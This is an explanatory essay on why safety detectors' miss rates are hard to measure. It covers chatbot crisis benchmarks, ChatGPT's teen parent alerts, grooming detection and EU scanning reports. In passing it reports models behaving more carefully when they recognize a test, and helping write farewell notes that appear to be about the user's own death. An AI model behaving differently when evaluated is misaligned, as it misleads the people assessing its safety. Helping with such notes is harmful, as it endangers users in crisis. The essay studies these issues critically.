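Clinicians may write clearer messages than people in distress. Nearly all the longer conversations in DistressBench have three user messages, which stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. A user therefore can't become angry or withdraw after a bad answer. Simulated users can react, but they may be too cooperative. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Most earlier tests focused on emergencies, so OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test of more ordinary conversations, developed with over 80 licensed experts.

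Crises can also be hard to recognize when they arrive as routine requests. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but many still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death, and a few helped write farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios for *Study* (2026). A test in which people only said they wanted to die would not have revealed this.

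A model may also recognize a test and respond more carefully than it would to a real user. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency in a fixed format, which few patients would do. A model could have seen the test during training, so Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably learned the answers.

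A model can detect that a conversation is artificial even if the test is private. Planted cases are harder to recognize if they come from ordinary accounts. A company can also check whether its system does equally well on artificial crises and real ones of the same type, though it would need an audit to find the real ones. A separate classifier is less likely than a chatbot to behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, but it may still detect artificial crises more easily than real ones if the artificial ones use stock phrases.

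### Comparing versions and covering rare crises

Constructed tests are most useful for checking whether a new version of a detector is better than the old one. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 test crises. The new version finds 30 of those but misses 10 that the old one found, so it misses 80. Because both versions were tested on the same crises, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. If each version had been tested on a different set of 1,000, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the engineers couldn't be sure that the new version was better. To make the same comparison with randomly sampled crises, they would have to read about a million conversations if 0.1% of conversations contained a crisis.

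The engineers still need to look at each type separately. Suppose a new version of the detector in the first table finds 99% of explicit crises instead of 98%, but 10% of oblique ones instead of 18%. Its test score rises from 90.0% to 90.1%, while its sensitivity in use falls from 50% to 46%.

DistressBench contains an example of a misleading overall score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 69.4%, but the newer version did better mainly because it returned fewer blank replies. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, the older one scored higher, 74.9% to 72.6%. Both findings matter to users, and only a test that gives both versions the same conversations could separate the two results so clearly.

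Constructed tests can also cover types of crisis that are too rare to sample. If 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis and 1% of those crises are of a particular type, auditors would have to read about 5 million conversations to find 50 examples of that type. Clinicians could write 50 examples much sooner, but only of types they have thought of.

Language models can't always supply the missing cases either. Yu and colleagues used them to generate most of their dataset, but the models refused to write several of the most serious scenarios, including one in which a chatbot facilitates simulated child abuse. The researchers decided against writing those by hand, partly for ethical reasons, so the test has no synthetic examples of some of the harms parents would most want a filter to catch.

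## Grooming and other harms that unfold over many messages

Grooming can take weeks, and most of its messages may be friendly. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) defines it as systematically building trust and an emotional connection to exploit someone. An adult who asks a child "Where are you from?" may just be making conversation, but the question is more worrying if the same adult has already asked whether the child is home alone.

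Some harms from chatbots also build up slowly, such as emotional dependence or a delusion that the chatbot keeps reinforcing. A test made of short excerpts can't measure how well a detector finds these harms. Yu and colleagues, for example, cut 344 real conversations, averaging about 12 turns, into 3,999 single exchanges. That suits testing a filter that must react immediately, but a filter could do well on every exchange and still miss a pattern visible only across the whole conversation.

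### The PAN 2012 competition

The best-known public test of grooming detection is PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a competition in which teams searched chat logs for predators. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012) describes the training data and one team's entry. In the training data, 142 of the 97,671 users (0.15%) were predators, and they took part in 2,015 of the 66,914 conversations (3%).

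The miss rate also depended on whether it was measured per message or per user. Peersman and colleagues trained a classifier on single messages, then scored each user by averaging the scores of that user's ten most suspicious messages. They tested it on chats held out from training, but used about half of those chats to choose the threshold.

| Unit | Found | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
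| Predators' messages | 11,153 of 15,702 | 29% | 53,563 messages |
| Predators | 56 of 60 | 7% | 93 users |

False alarms accumulate if a detector flags a user after any one suspicious message, though this method is simpler than combining evidence from many messages. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Combining evidence avoids this but delays detection until those messages arrive.

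A third possible unit is the pair of users. Suppose an adult grooms ten children and the detector flags two of the chats. The miss rate is 0% for offenders but 80% for pairs. The offender miss rate may be enough for banning the adult, but the platform also needs to find the other eight children.

PAN ranked the teams by an F-score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* (sensitivity):

F = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

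The organizers set β to 0.5, which favors precision, to save police officers' time. Two of the Antwerp team's systems show the effect, with scores calculated here from their counts.

| System | Predators found, out of 60 | False alarms | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier, averaged by user | 56 | 93 | 0.43 |
| Final combined system | 51 | 3 | 0.92 |

The second system missed nine predators instead of four, yet scored more than twice as high. Peersman and colleagues objected to this choice of metric. The first system had narrowed more than 32,000 users to 149 for an officer to check, which seems like little work for finding five more predators.

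On the competition's final test data, their combined system found 152 predators and raised only 18 false alarms, but its recall fell from 85% to 60%. It still scored 0.81 and came sixth of 16. A system with no false alarms could have reached the winning score of 0.93 while missing 26% of the predators.

Teams also had to pick out the lines most typical of predatory behavior, and did much worse. The best F-score was 0.48, with β set to 3 to favor recall, and the team that won the first task scored almost zero. PAN gave no guidelines on which lines counted, so the low scores may partly reflect different definitions.

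### What the decoys change

The predators in the PAN data were chatting with adult volunteers for a website called Perverted Justice. The volunteers posed as adolescents in chat rooms, and the site published their chats with adults who approached them.

A decoy wants the suspect to keep writing, whereas a child may change the subject or block the adult. Decoys also have a reason to draw out explicit statements, which can be used as evidence. A cautious groomer who never wrote anything incriminating is unlikely to appear on the site. Because of this spectrum bias, the measured sensitivity is probably higher than the detector's sensitivity to groomers who approach real children.

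A classifier may also learn to recognize the website's chats instead of grooming, since many of PAN's harmless chats were about unrelated subjects such as programming. Peersman and colleagues raise a similar concern about earlier research that took some of its features from the same site. Their own system sometimes labeled both people in a chat as predators. They suspect this happened because the decoys, who may reply differently from real children, were echoing the predators' vocabulary.

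The bias could conceivably run the other way, because a frightened child's replies might contain clues that a decoy's lack. To find out, researchers would need chats with real victims, which they can rarely get.

### Miss rates by a deadline

PAN's teams could read each chat to the end before deciding, but a flag that arrives after a child has been abused is too late to protect that child. A miss rate by a deadline takes this into account:

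miss rate by deadline *d* = share of real cases that the detector had not flagged by *d*

Suppose 100 adults each groom one child, and every case ends in abuse unless somebody intervenes. To test a detector, engineers replay the stored chats one message at a time and record when the detector first flags each pair.

| First flag | Pairs | Miss rate if flags up to this point count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first sexual message | 30 | 70% |
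| Later, but before the abuse | 25 | 45% |
| After the abuse, but before anyone reports it | 20 | 25% |
| After a report | 10 | 15% |
| Never | 15 | |

A platform could truthfully report a miss rate of 15% even though the detector gave no warning in time for 45 of the 100 children. The late flags may still stop the adult from approaching another child.

Once the detector is in use, setting the deadline at the abuse itself causes the same problem that treatment causes in follow-up studies of suicide screening. If the platform blocks every adult flagged in time, the only abuse left to count is abuse the detector failed to prevent, so the miss rate appears to be 100%. A deadline counted from first contact, such as 50 messages or seven days, avoids this because it doesn't depend on whether abuse follows. However, some children will be abused before such a deadline, and others will still be safe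 long after it.

Researchers have since developed scores that penalize delay. In 2016 David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed one in which a missed case costs 1 and a correct flag after *k* messages costs:

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

Here *o* works as a soft deadline. If *o* is 50, a flag after 40 messages receives almost no penalty, one after 50 receives a penalty of 0.5, and one after 60 is penalized nearly as much as a miss.

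Matthias Vogt, Ulf Leser and Alan Akbik applied early detection to grooming in 2021. Their dataset combines harmless chats from PAN 2012 with complete chats between predators and decoys. They multiply an F-score by a speed factor, which is lower when correct flags typically take more messages. The combined score can't replace a miss rate at a stated deadline, because a score of 0.72 could mean an F-score of 0.9 and a speed of 0.8, or the reverse.

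### User reports, police cases and late disclosure

Platforms can compare their flags with cases they learn about in other ways, but each source leaves out many children. User reports come from people who realized something was wrong and were willing to say so. A child who thinks of the adult as a friend, or whom the adult has threatened, may not report anything.

Suppose 1,000 children are each groomed by a different adult, and 100 of them report it, mostly because the adult was blunt. The detector flagged 80 of the reported cases and 270 of the other 900, so it agrees with 80% of user reports but has a sensitivity of only 35%. Agreement with reports can also underestimate sensitivity if the platform blocks flagged adults before children have a reason to report them. Combining flags and reports in a capture-recapture estimate would not avoid the problem, because the two lists are not independent,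 as that method requires.

Another problem with police cases is that many start with a platform's own report. Suppose 70 of 100 police cases began with the detector's flags, and the detector had also flagged 6 of the other 30. Its sensitivity would appear to be 76%, but it flagged only 20% of the cases that police learned of in some other way, and that 20% doesn't account for crimes that nobody noticed.

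The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows that police also differ in what they record. Germany counted 19,344 child victims in 2024, but some of those cases may not have involved the internet. Finland counted 1,045 and warned that the true number was probably larger, because staff have to label online cases by hand. Denmark received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases. In 2023 Swedish police worked through a backlog of low-priority reports dating back to 2018, so a case can also enter the statistics years late.

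Many victims of child sexual abuse tell nobody for years, and some never do. Lawsuits reveal a few cases. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) mentions an Iowa suit alleging that a 13-year-old girl was introduced to an adult predator. Waiting for more disclosures delays the estimate and also changes it. Suppose 100 of the children groomed in one year disclose it within a year, and the detector had flagged 70 of them. Another 300 disclose it over the next decade, and the detector had flagged 120 of those. Estimated sensitivity falls from 70% to 48%, and it still excludes the children who never tell anyone.

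By then the platform may be unable to check what its detector did. Under the recitals of the EU's current law on voluntary scanning, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet*, providers should delete scanning data immediately if they find nothing suspicious, and otherwise within 12 months of detection. If the chat itself still exists, engineers could run a newer detector on it, but that would not show whether the old one had missed it.

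### Roblox's Sentinel

Roblox has run a detector called Sentinel since late 2024 and has made it open source. Sentinel converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with two collections of chat messages. One contains ordinary chat from users with clean records, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators had found to endanger children. A message closer to the second collection gets a higher risk score.

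Roblox measures the skewness of a user's scores as well as their average, because a few dangerous messages among many harmless ones barely raise the average. Skewness is high when most scores are low and a few are far above the rest. If 3 of a user's 100 messages score 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.03 and the skewness is about 5.5. Another user whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.06 has the same average but a skewness of zero. Skewness is less useful when many of a user's messages are dangerous, and falls to about 0.9 if 30 of the 100 messages score 1. Sentinel can also flag a user whose messages strongly resemble the dangerous collection, which should catch such cases. Analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, then investigate flagged users.

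In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, so that is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Roblox has told US senator Chuck Grassley that it changed its reporting threshold to submit fewer reports that aren't actionable, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

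Roblox says that 35% of the cases it detected in those six months were due to this proactive approach. This is a share of detected cases rather than all cases, so it is not Sentinel's sensitivity. If Roblox detected half of all cases by any method, Sentinel led to the detection of 17.5% of all cases. If Roblox detected a tenth, the figure would be 3.5%. Sentinel's sensitivity could be higher than its share of all cases, because it might eventually have flagged some cases that users reported first. Roblox has not published a miss rate, either overall or by a deadline.

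The 13,000 examples come from cases that moderators had already recognized, so Sentinel may miss the same kinds of cases they do. Roblox says the design can also detect new patterns. Engineers could test this by removing every example of one known tactic from the collection, then measuring how many cases involving that tactic Sentinel still flags and after how many messages.

### What providers tell the European Commission

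EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so providers that want to scan them for child sexual abuse need an exemption. In return they must report on their scanning each year. Five companies did so for 2023 and 2024.

| Provider | Error rate, 2023 and 2024 | How the provider calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14%, 0.54% | Share of flagged items that reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32%, 0.12% | Share of items acted on that it later restored |
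| Yubo | 20%, 13% | Share of grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0%, 0% | Share of appeals that succeeded, with no appeals counted |
| Microsoft | None | Not enough data |

These rates all measure false alarms, not misses. They also aren't comparable with each other. Google's covers matches with known images, a much easier task than recognizing grooming. Meta's depends on whether users appeal, so wrongly blocking a user who doesn't appeal counts as a correct decision. Google told the Commission that it also monitors recall, but the report gives no figure for it.

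Yubo, a social app, was the only one of the five to report detecting grooming. The Commission gives Yubo's "accuracy rate" as 87%, meaning that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags, which is precision rather than sensitivity. The Commission then cites research in which machine learning detected grooming with 92% accuracy, but this is overall accuracy, which is nearly useless when cases are rare.

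The report also gives NCMEC's count of grooming reports concerning the EU, which rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Without a miss rate, nobody can tell how much of that rise came from more grooming and how much from more detection or reporting.

The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the exemption proportionately balances child protection and privacy. It also found "no indications" that the exemption was disproportionate, but this is weak evidence because the data were so poor.

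The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension. A new temporary law took effect in the summer and runs until 3 April 2028. It again requires providers to report false positives, but its recitals do not mention reporting misses. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains that Parliament insisted on excluding end-to-end encrypted communications, which the provider cannot read. Any grooming in those chats adds to the detector's misses.

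Permanent rules are still under negotiation. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that the talks were due to end on 8 December, but that negotiators had not yet agreed on important points, including whether voluntary scanning may cover grooming. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, described in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), at least nine governments want to include grooming, while Parliament would allow scanning only for known images. Under Parliament's version, providers could not legally run a grooming detector on private messages, so its miss rate on those messages would in effect be 100%.

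### Reading children's private messages

The privacy objection to random audits is stronger when many of the people in the chats are children. A few might be abused children confiding in an adult they trust, and the law's recitals stress that such children need confidential communication. The recitals also say that scanning technology should look for suspicious patterns in text without being able to deduce what the messages are about, but a human auditor has to understand the messages to judge them.

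Critics of the scanning itself would object even more strongly to such an audit. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has called voluntary scanning "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2025). In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), he also publicized an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

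Supporters reply that failing to look also harms children. The EPP Group, the center-right group in the European Parliament, said that up to 55,000 reports of child abuse a day were missed while the exemption had lapsed. That figure looks far too high for the EU. NCMEC received about 54,000 reports a day worldwide in 2024, and only about 2,600 of those concerned the EU. Most reports were also about images, so they are little help in estimating how many groomed children a detector would find.

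A better argument for audits is that nobody can judge whether scanning everyone's messages is proportionate without knowing how much abuse the scanning finds and misses. If a platform already scans billions of messages by machine, having reviewers read 20,000 chats would affect few additional people. But being read by a person is a more serious intrusion than being scanned, and a sample of that size might contain too few missed cases to be informative.

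Consent is less useful for studying grooming than for auditing chatbot conversations, because both people in a chat would have to agree and a groomer has good reason to refuse. Yu and colleagues got permission from 15 teenagers and their parents, then let the teenagers choose which parts of their chatbot conversations to share. This was considerate, but a teenager hiding a relationship with an adult would probably leave those messages out.

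Auditors could intrude on fewer people by sampling only chats between an adult and a child with no known connection. If these made up 1% of chats but contained 80% of the grooming, reviewers would find a missed case about 80 times as often, provided the detector missed the same share of cases in them as elsewhere. The estimate would not cover the other 20%, including grooming by relatives and by adults who had lied about their age. Running chats from confirmed cases through the detector would intrude even less, but it would test only for kinds of grooming already discovered.

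The permanent law may rule out random audits. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants to allow only targeted surveillance of users, with a judge's permission. A provider then probably couldn't read a random sample of other users' chats, so it would have no direct way to estimate how many groomers nobody had suspected.

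## When counts of tests and alerts mislead

In October 2026 the US nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had introduced for teenagers in August. Tech Times UK reported one result in its headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The miss rate can't be calculated from these two numbers because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts the system should have sent, so it would be a mistake to read them as a miss rate of over 99%.

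### Two alerts and 450 prompts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk in the teenager's conversations. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers sent 450 prompts from one linked account that they had registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. The parent account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating.

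Dividing by 251 instead of 450 still gives a miss rate of 99%, but 251 is also the wrong denominator. The psychiatrists judged whether the reply should mention a crisis resource, and a prompt about mania or drug use might also call for one. OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", which at first meant suicide, self-harm and violence. It added eating disorders on 10 September, more than two weeks after this round of testing began, so prompts about eating disorders sent before then could not have triggered an alert.

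These counts also use the wrong unit, and the apparent miss rate depends almost entirely on which unit we count. One alert can cover a whole conversation, and a parent doesn't need 30 emails about the same evening.

| Unit | Number tested | Number with an alert | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 450 | 2 | 99.6% |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | 251 | 2 | 99.2% |
| Subjects (suicide or self-harm, and eating disorders) | 2 | 2 | 0% |
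| Accounts | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The most useful unit to count would be a conversation serious enough that a parent should hear about it. The detector may well miss a large share of these conversations, since neither alert was repeated when later conversations returned to the same subjects. To calculate that share, someone would have to decide which conversations were serious enough, and OpenAI has not published its own standard.

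The number of alerts also doesn't show how quickly they arrived. Before the launch, testers had sent 990 prompts from another 13-year-old's account and again received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. OpenAI's target is one hour, which both of the later alerts met and neither of these did.

### A dozen accounts and no alerts

A smaller experiment in the same assessment is better evidence. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and used each to play one of four invented teenagers. One wanted to end her life, one asked how to cut herself more deeply, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

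Here each account is one case and every case plainly involved a crisis, so the measured miss rate is 100%. If there were 13 accounts, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate would start at 75%. This interval treats the accounts as independent, although several shared the same character. If we instead count each of the four characters as one case, the interval starts at 40%.

OpenAI's main objection is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. A spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before the three hours were up, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it did not say how many. If there were five such accounts, the interval for the miss rate would start at 48%. The objection hardly affects the 450-prompt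 test, which ran for weeks.

A three-hour delay would also matter to parents, who may link the accounts because they are worried that day. OpenAI says the delay comes from identity checks that stop it from connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, which is a good reason for a delay. But OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the assessment.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of any one disclosure. This is plausible, but the account that produced the later alerts was also paid and had been linked for longer than the new accounts, which were free. One of those alerts is from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so it fits the theory only if that account had built up enough history by then. A clearer experiment would link a set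 of new accounts, use half for homework and half for conversations about self-harm over two weeks, and then send the same disclosure from all of them.

### More hotlines and more missed referrals

The assessment also reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals, a figure that looks much more like a miss rate. The denominator is 201 prompts that psychiatrists had marked in advance and that testers sent both before and after the launch.

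| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The published figure comes from the fourth row. The failure rate after the launch would be 77% if only referring the teenager to a hotline counted as a success, and 6% if urging them to tell an adult were enough. Common Sense Media calls its 95% standard a "detection threshold", but all these figures describe the chatbot's reply. A chatbot that urges a teenager to talk to an adult has usually detected that something is wrong, even when its reply is counted as a failure.

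The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it did not measure how often its reviewers agreed, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that larger-scale data show an increase in the number of hotlines displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both sides could be right if the number of teenagers in crisis also rose. Suppose 1,000 teenagers were in crisis in July and 33% of them saw a hotline, while 2,000 were in crisis in September, after schools reopened, and 23% saw one. The number who saw a hotline would rise from 330 to 460, but the share who didn't would also rise, from 67% to 77%.

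Unnecessary referrals would also raise the count. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of them.

### OpenAI's figures on teenage use

On the day the assessment came out, OpenAI published *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which describes early results from the teenage version and new study tools. Geo News, carrying a Reuters story, reported three of its figures: teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, fewer than 2% use it for over three hours straight, and users took a break or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared.

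These figures have similar problems, though none of them is about crises. We can't learn much about heavy users from the average. If 98% of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes, even though 20,000 of every million teenage users would be spending four hours a day on it.

The break-reminder figure leaves out every conversation where no reminder appeared. Suppose 1,000 teenagers have been chatting for too long, 100 of them see a reminder, and 50 of those stop. The success rate is 50% by OpenAI's measure, but at most 5% of the teenagers who needed a break took one because of a reminder. If all 1,000 had seen a reminder and 500 had stopped, OpenAI's measure would still be 50%.

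Reminders may be rare. Common Sense Media's testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of over 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. OpenAI's figure also lacks a comparison, since some users would have left within five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group.

### Four counts that fit opposite miss rates

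Companies and testers often publish how many tests they ran, how many a system passed, how many alerts it sent or how many cases it removed. Either a very good detector or a very bad one could produce any of these counts.

| Published count | A detector that misses 5% | A detector that misses 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tests run | 400 involve a crisis, and it finds 380 | 400 involve a crisis, and it finds 20 |
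| 950 of 1,000 tests passed | 500 involve a crisis; it misses 25 and raises 25 false alarms | 40 involve a crisis; it misses 38 and raises 12 false alarms |
| 1,000 alerts sent | 950 are real, out of 1,000 crises | 50 are real, out of 1,000 crises |
| 9,500 cases removed | There were 10,000 | There were 190,000 |

The number of tests run measures only effort. Common Sense Media's total of more than 4,000 prompts includes homework assignments and questions about ChatGPT's favorite color, which couldn't reveal a missed crisis.

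The number of tests passed depends on how hard the tests were. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that several chatbots often handled clear mental health prompts well in brief exchanges but did much worse in long conversations. A test made up of single prompts would have given them a high score and missed the problem.

Counts of alerts and removals are even harder to interpret because they depend on how many crises there were. A rise could mean that the detector improved, that it started raising more false alarms or that more people were in danger.

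Meta's "proactive rate" looks like a solution because it is a percentage. It is the share of the posts Meta acted on that its own systems found before any user reported them:

proactive rate = posts acted on that Meta found first / all posts acted on

Meta's proactive rate is the share of the posts it acts on that its detectors found before users reported them, so it leaves out harmful posts that Meta never acts on. Suppose Meta acts on 1,000 posts, of which its detectors found 950 and users reported 50, giving a proactive rate of 95%. If there were no other harmful posts, the detectors missed 5% of them, but if there were 19,000 in total, the detectors missed 95%. If Meta ignored 40 of the 50 posts users reported, its proactive rate would rise to 99%.

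This gap can be large in practice. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, while its published proactive rate for hate speech was about 97%. Facebook replied that it also limits the spread of posts it doesn't remove, and that the share of views that go to hate speech is a better measure. That is a fair point about measuring harm to readers, but it is also a reason not to treat the proactive rate as evidence that little hate speech gets through. Similarly, Roblox's statement that 35% of the cases it detected came from proactive detection doesn't show how many cases it missed.

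### What a clean run of tests proves

A company may also report that its system passed every test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong such evidence is by using a likelihood ratio. This is the chance of the result if the system has a high failure rate, divided by its chance if the rate is low. If the two rates are *p* and *q*, then for *n* independent tests with no failures:

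likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the lower rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and testers send it 520 prompts, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench. It would pass all of them 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

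The same clean run is far more informative about common failures. The last column below shows how many clean tests are needed to reach a ratio of 1 to 20.

| Failure rates compared | Ratio after 520 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | about 6,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | about 600 |
| 10% and 5% | practically zero | 56 |

Kaur therefore still sees value in safety benchmarks, which can provide a lot of evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred prompts but very little about those that happen once in 100,000.

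A company could report "520 checks, no misses" after testing its crisis detector on 520 crises or after auditors read 520 random unflagged conversations. If the detector finds all 520 crises, its miss rate for crises of that kind is almost certainly below 1%. In the running example, finding no misses in 520 random unflagged conversations is 0.95 times as likely with a miss rate of 20% as with one of 10%, so the audit barely helps distinguish those rates.

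The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rewording one prompt 520 times is closer to one test than to 520. A few well-chosen tests can provide far more evidence than many ordinary ones. Kaur gives the example of testers whose methods would expose a failure in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system but 10% of attempts on a safe one. An attempt that finds no failure then has a ratio of 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. If the methods succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, the result would provide no evidence, however high the success rate was.

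### In defense of counts

Counts do have advantages over rates, the simplest being that they show how little data there is. Ash offered crisis resources in "100% of crises" in its random sample, but "six out of six" is just as short and lets the reader see that the sample is too small to rely on.

OpenAI can also decide from a single case that a failure shouldn't happen, without knowing how often it does. One tester told ChatGPT about hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then said it had been a joke and asked it to forget everything. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory. In another conversation, about disordered eating, ChatGPT invited the user to rate the app after about an hour.

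Kaur separates whether a system can fail in some way from how often it does. If there is a 5% chance that testers would wrongly report that they had reproduced a failure, such a report has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the failure being possible. If the failure is rare, no number of clean tests would do much to refute the report. But one failure in 520 prompts is weak evidence about frequency, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.54 in favor of a rate of 0.1% over 0.05%. When the rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favors the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at the higher one.

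Common Sense Media's test of a dozen new accounts can't establish the miss rate across millions of teenagers. The best defense of the test is that, if even a few of those accounts had been linked for long enough, it shows that a teenager can talk explicitly about suicide without OpenAI alerting a parent. Many parents would reasonably want to know that before relying on the alerts.

Counts are also useful for spotting sudden changes. If a platform's alerts fall from 1,000 a day to 50 while the number of users stays the same, engineers should look for a fault without waiting for an audit.

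Rates can mislead as badly as counts when the denominator is wrong. The Ash researchers could divide the same three failures by 20,000, 800 or 80. A company can lower its failure rate by adding easy cases to the denominator, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell.

### Natural frequencies

Psychologists have found that people reason better about risk when they see counts and denominators together. Natural frequencies present them this way by describing how a single group of cases divides up. In the running example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are crises, and the detector flags 800 of those along with 4,995 harmless conversations. The usual alternative is to give a prevalence of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, and leave the reader to combine them with Bayes' rule.

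Gerd Gigerenzer asked 160 gynecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. When they were given percentages, 21% chose the right answer, which was about 1 in 10. After a short training session in converting percentages to natural frequencies, 87% did. The gain is usually smaller. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities and 24% when they saw natural frequencies.

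Frequencies can also mislead if their denominators differ. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A platform should use the same denominator throughout. "It misses 200 of every 1,000 crises" and "1 in 5,000 unflagged conversations is a missed crisis" are natural frequencies that could both describe the same detector, but a reader who sees only the second will probably think the detector is excellent.

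### What the law asks companies to report

California and the European Union have passed laws that require some companies to publish figures on detection. One law requires a count, and the other requires something like a rate.

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, sets reporting rules for operators of companion chatbots. From July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

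The law doesn't require operators to report how many users were in crisis, so a low count of hotline referrals could mean that few were or that the chatbot overlooked most of them. An operator could double its count by showing a hotline to anyone who mentions a bad day, and a user who sees the hotline ten times may be counted ten times. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. Those measurements might provide a denominator, but the law limits the annual report to a list of items that doesn't include the number of users in crisis.

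The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which is useful because a detector that works well in English may miss far more cases in Estonian.

However, the Act itself doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report overall accuracy, which was nearly 95% for Wei and colleagues' keyword filter even though the filter missed two-thirds of toxic comments. Or the platform could report the share of removals it later reversed, as Meta did for its scanning of private messages. The European Commission adopted standard reporting templates in 2024, but figures in the same format still aren't comparable if platforms calculate them differently.

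The European duty is closer to what a parent needs, because recall would count as an indicator of accuracy and a platform could choose to report it. California's count is easier to verify and harder to redefine. Either law would be much more informative if it also required platforms to report the raw results of a random audit, including how many unflagged cases reviewers read and how many crises they found. Reading 20,000 conversations would be a heavy burden for a small operator, so regulators might let it use a shared set of test conversations instead.

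### Seven items for a report

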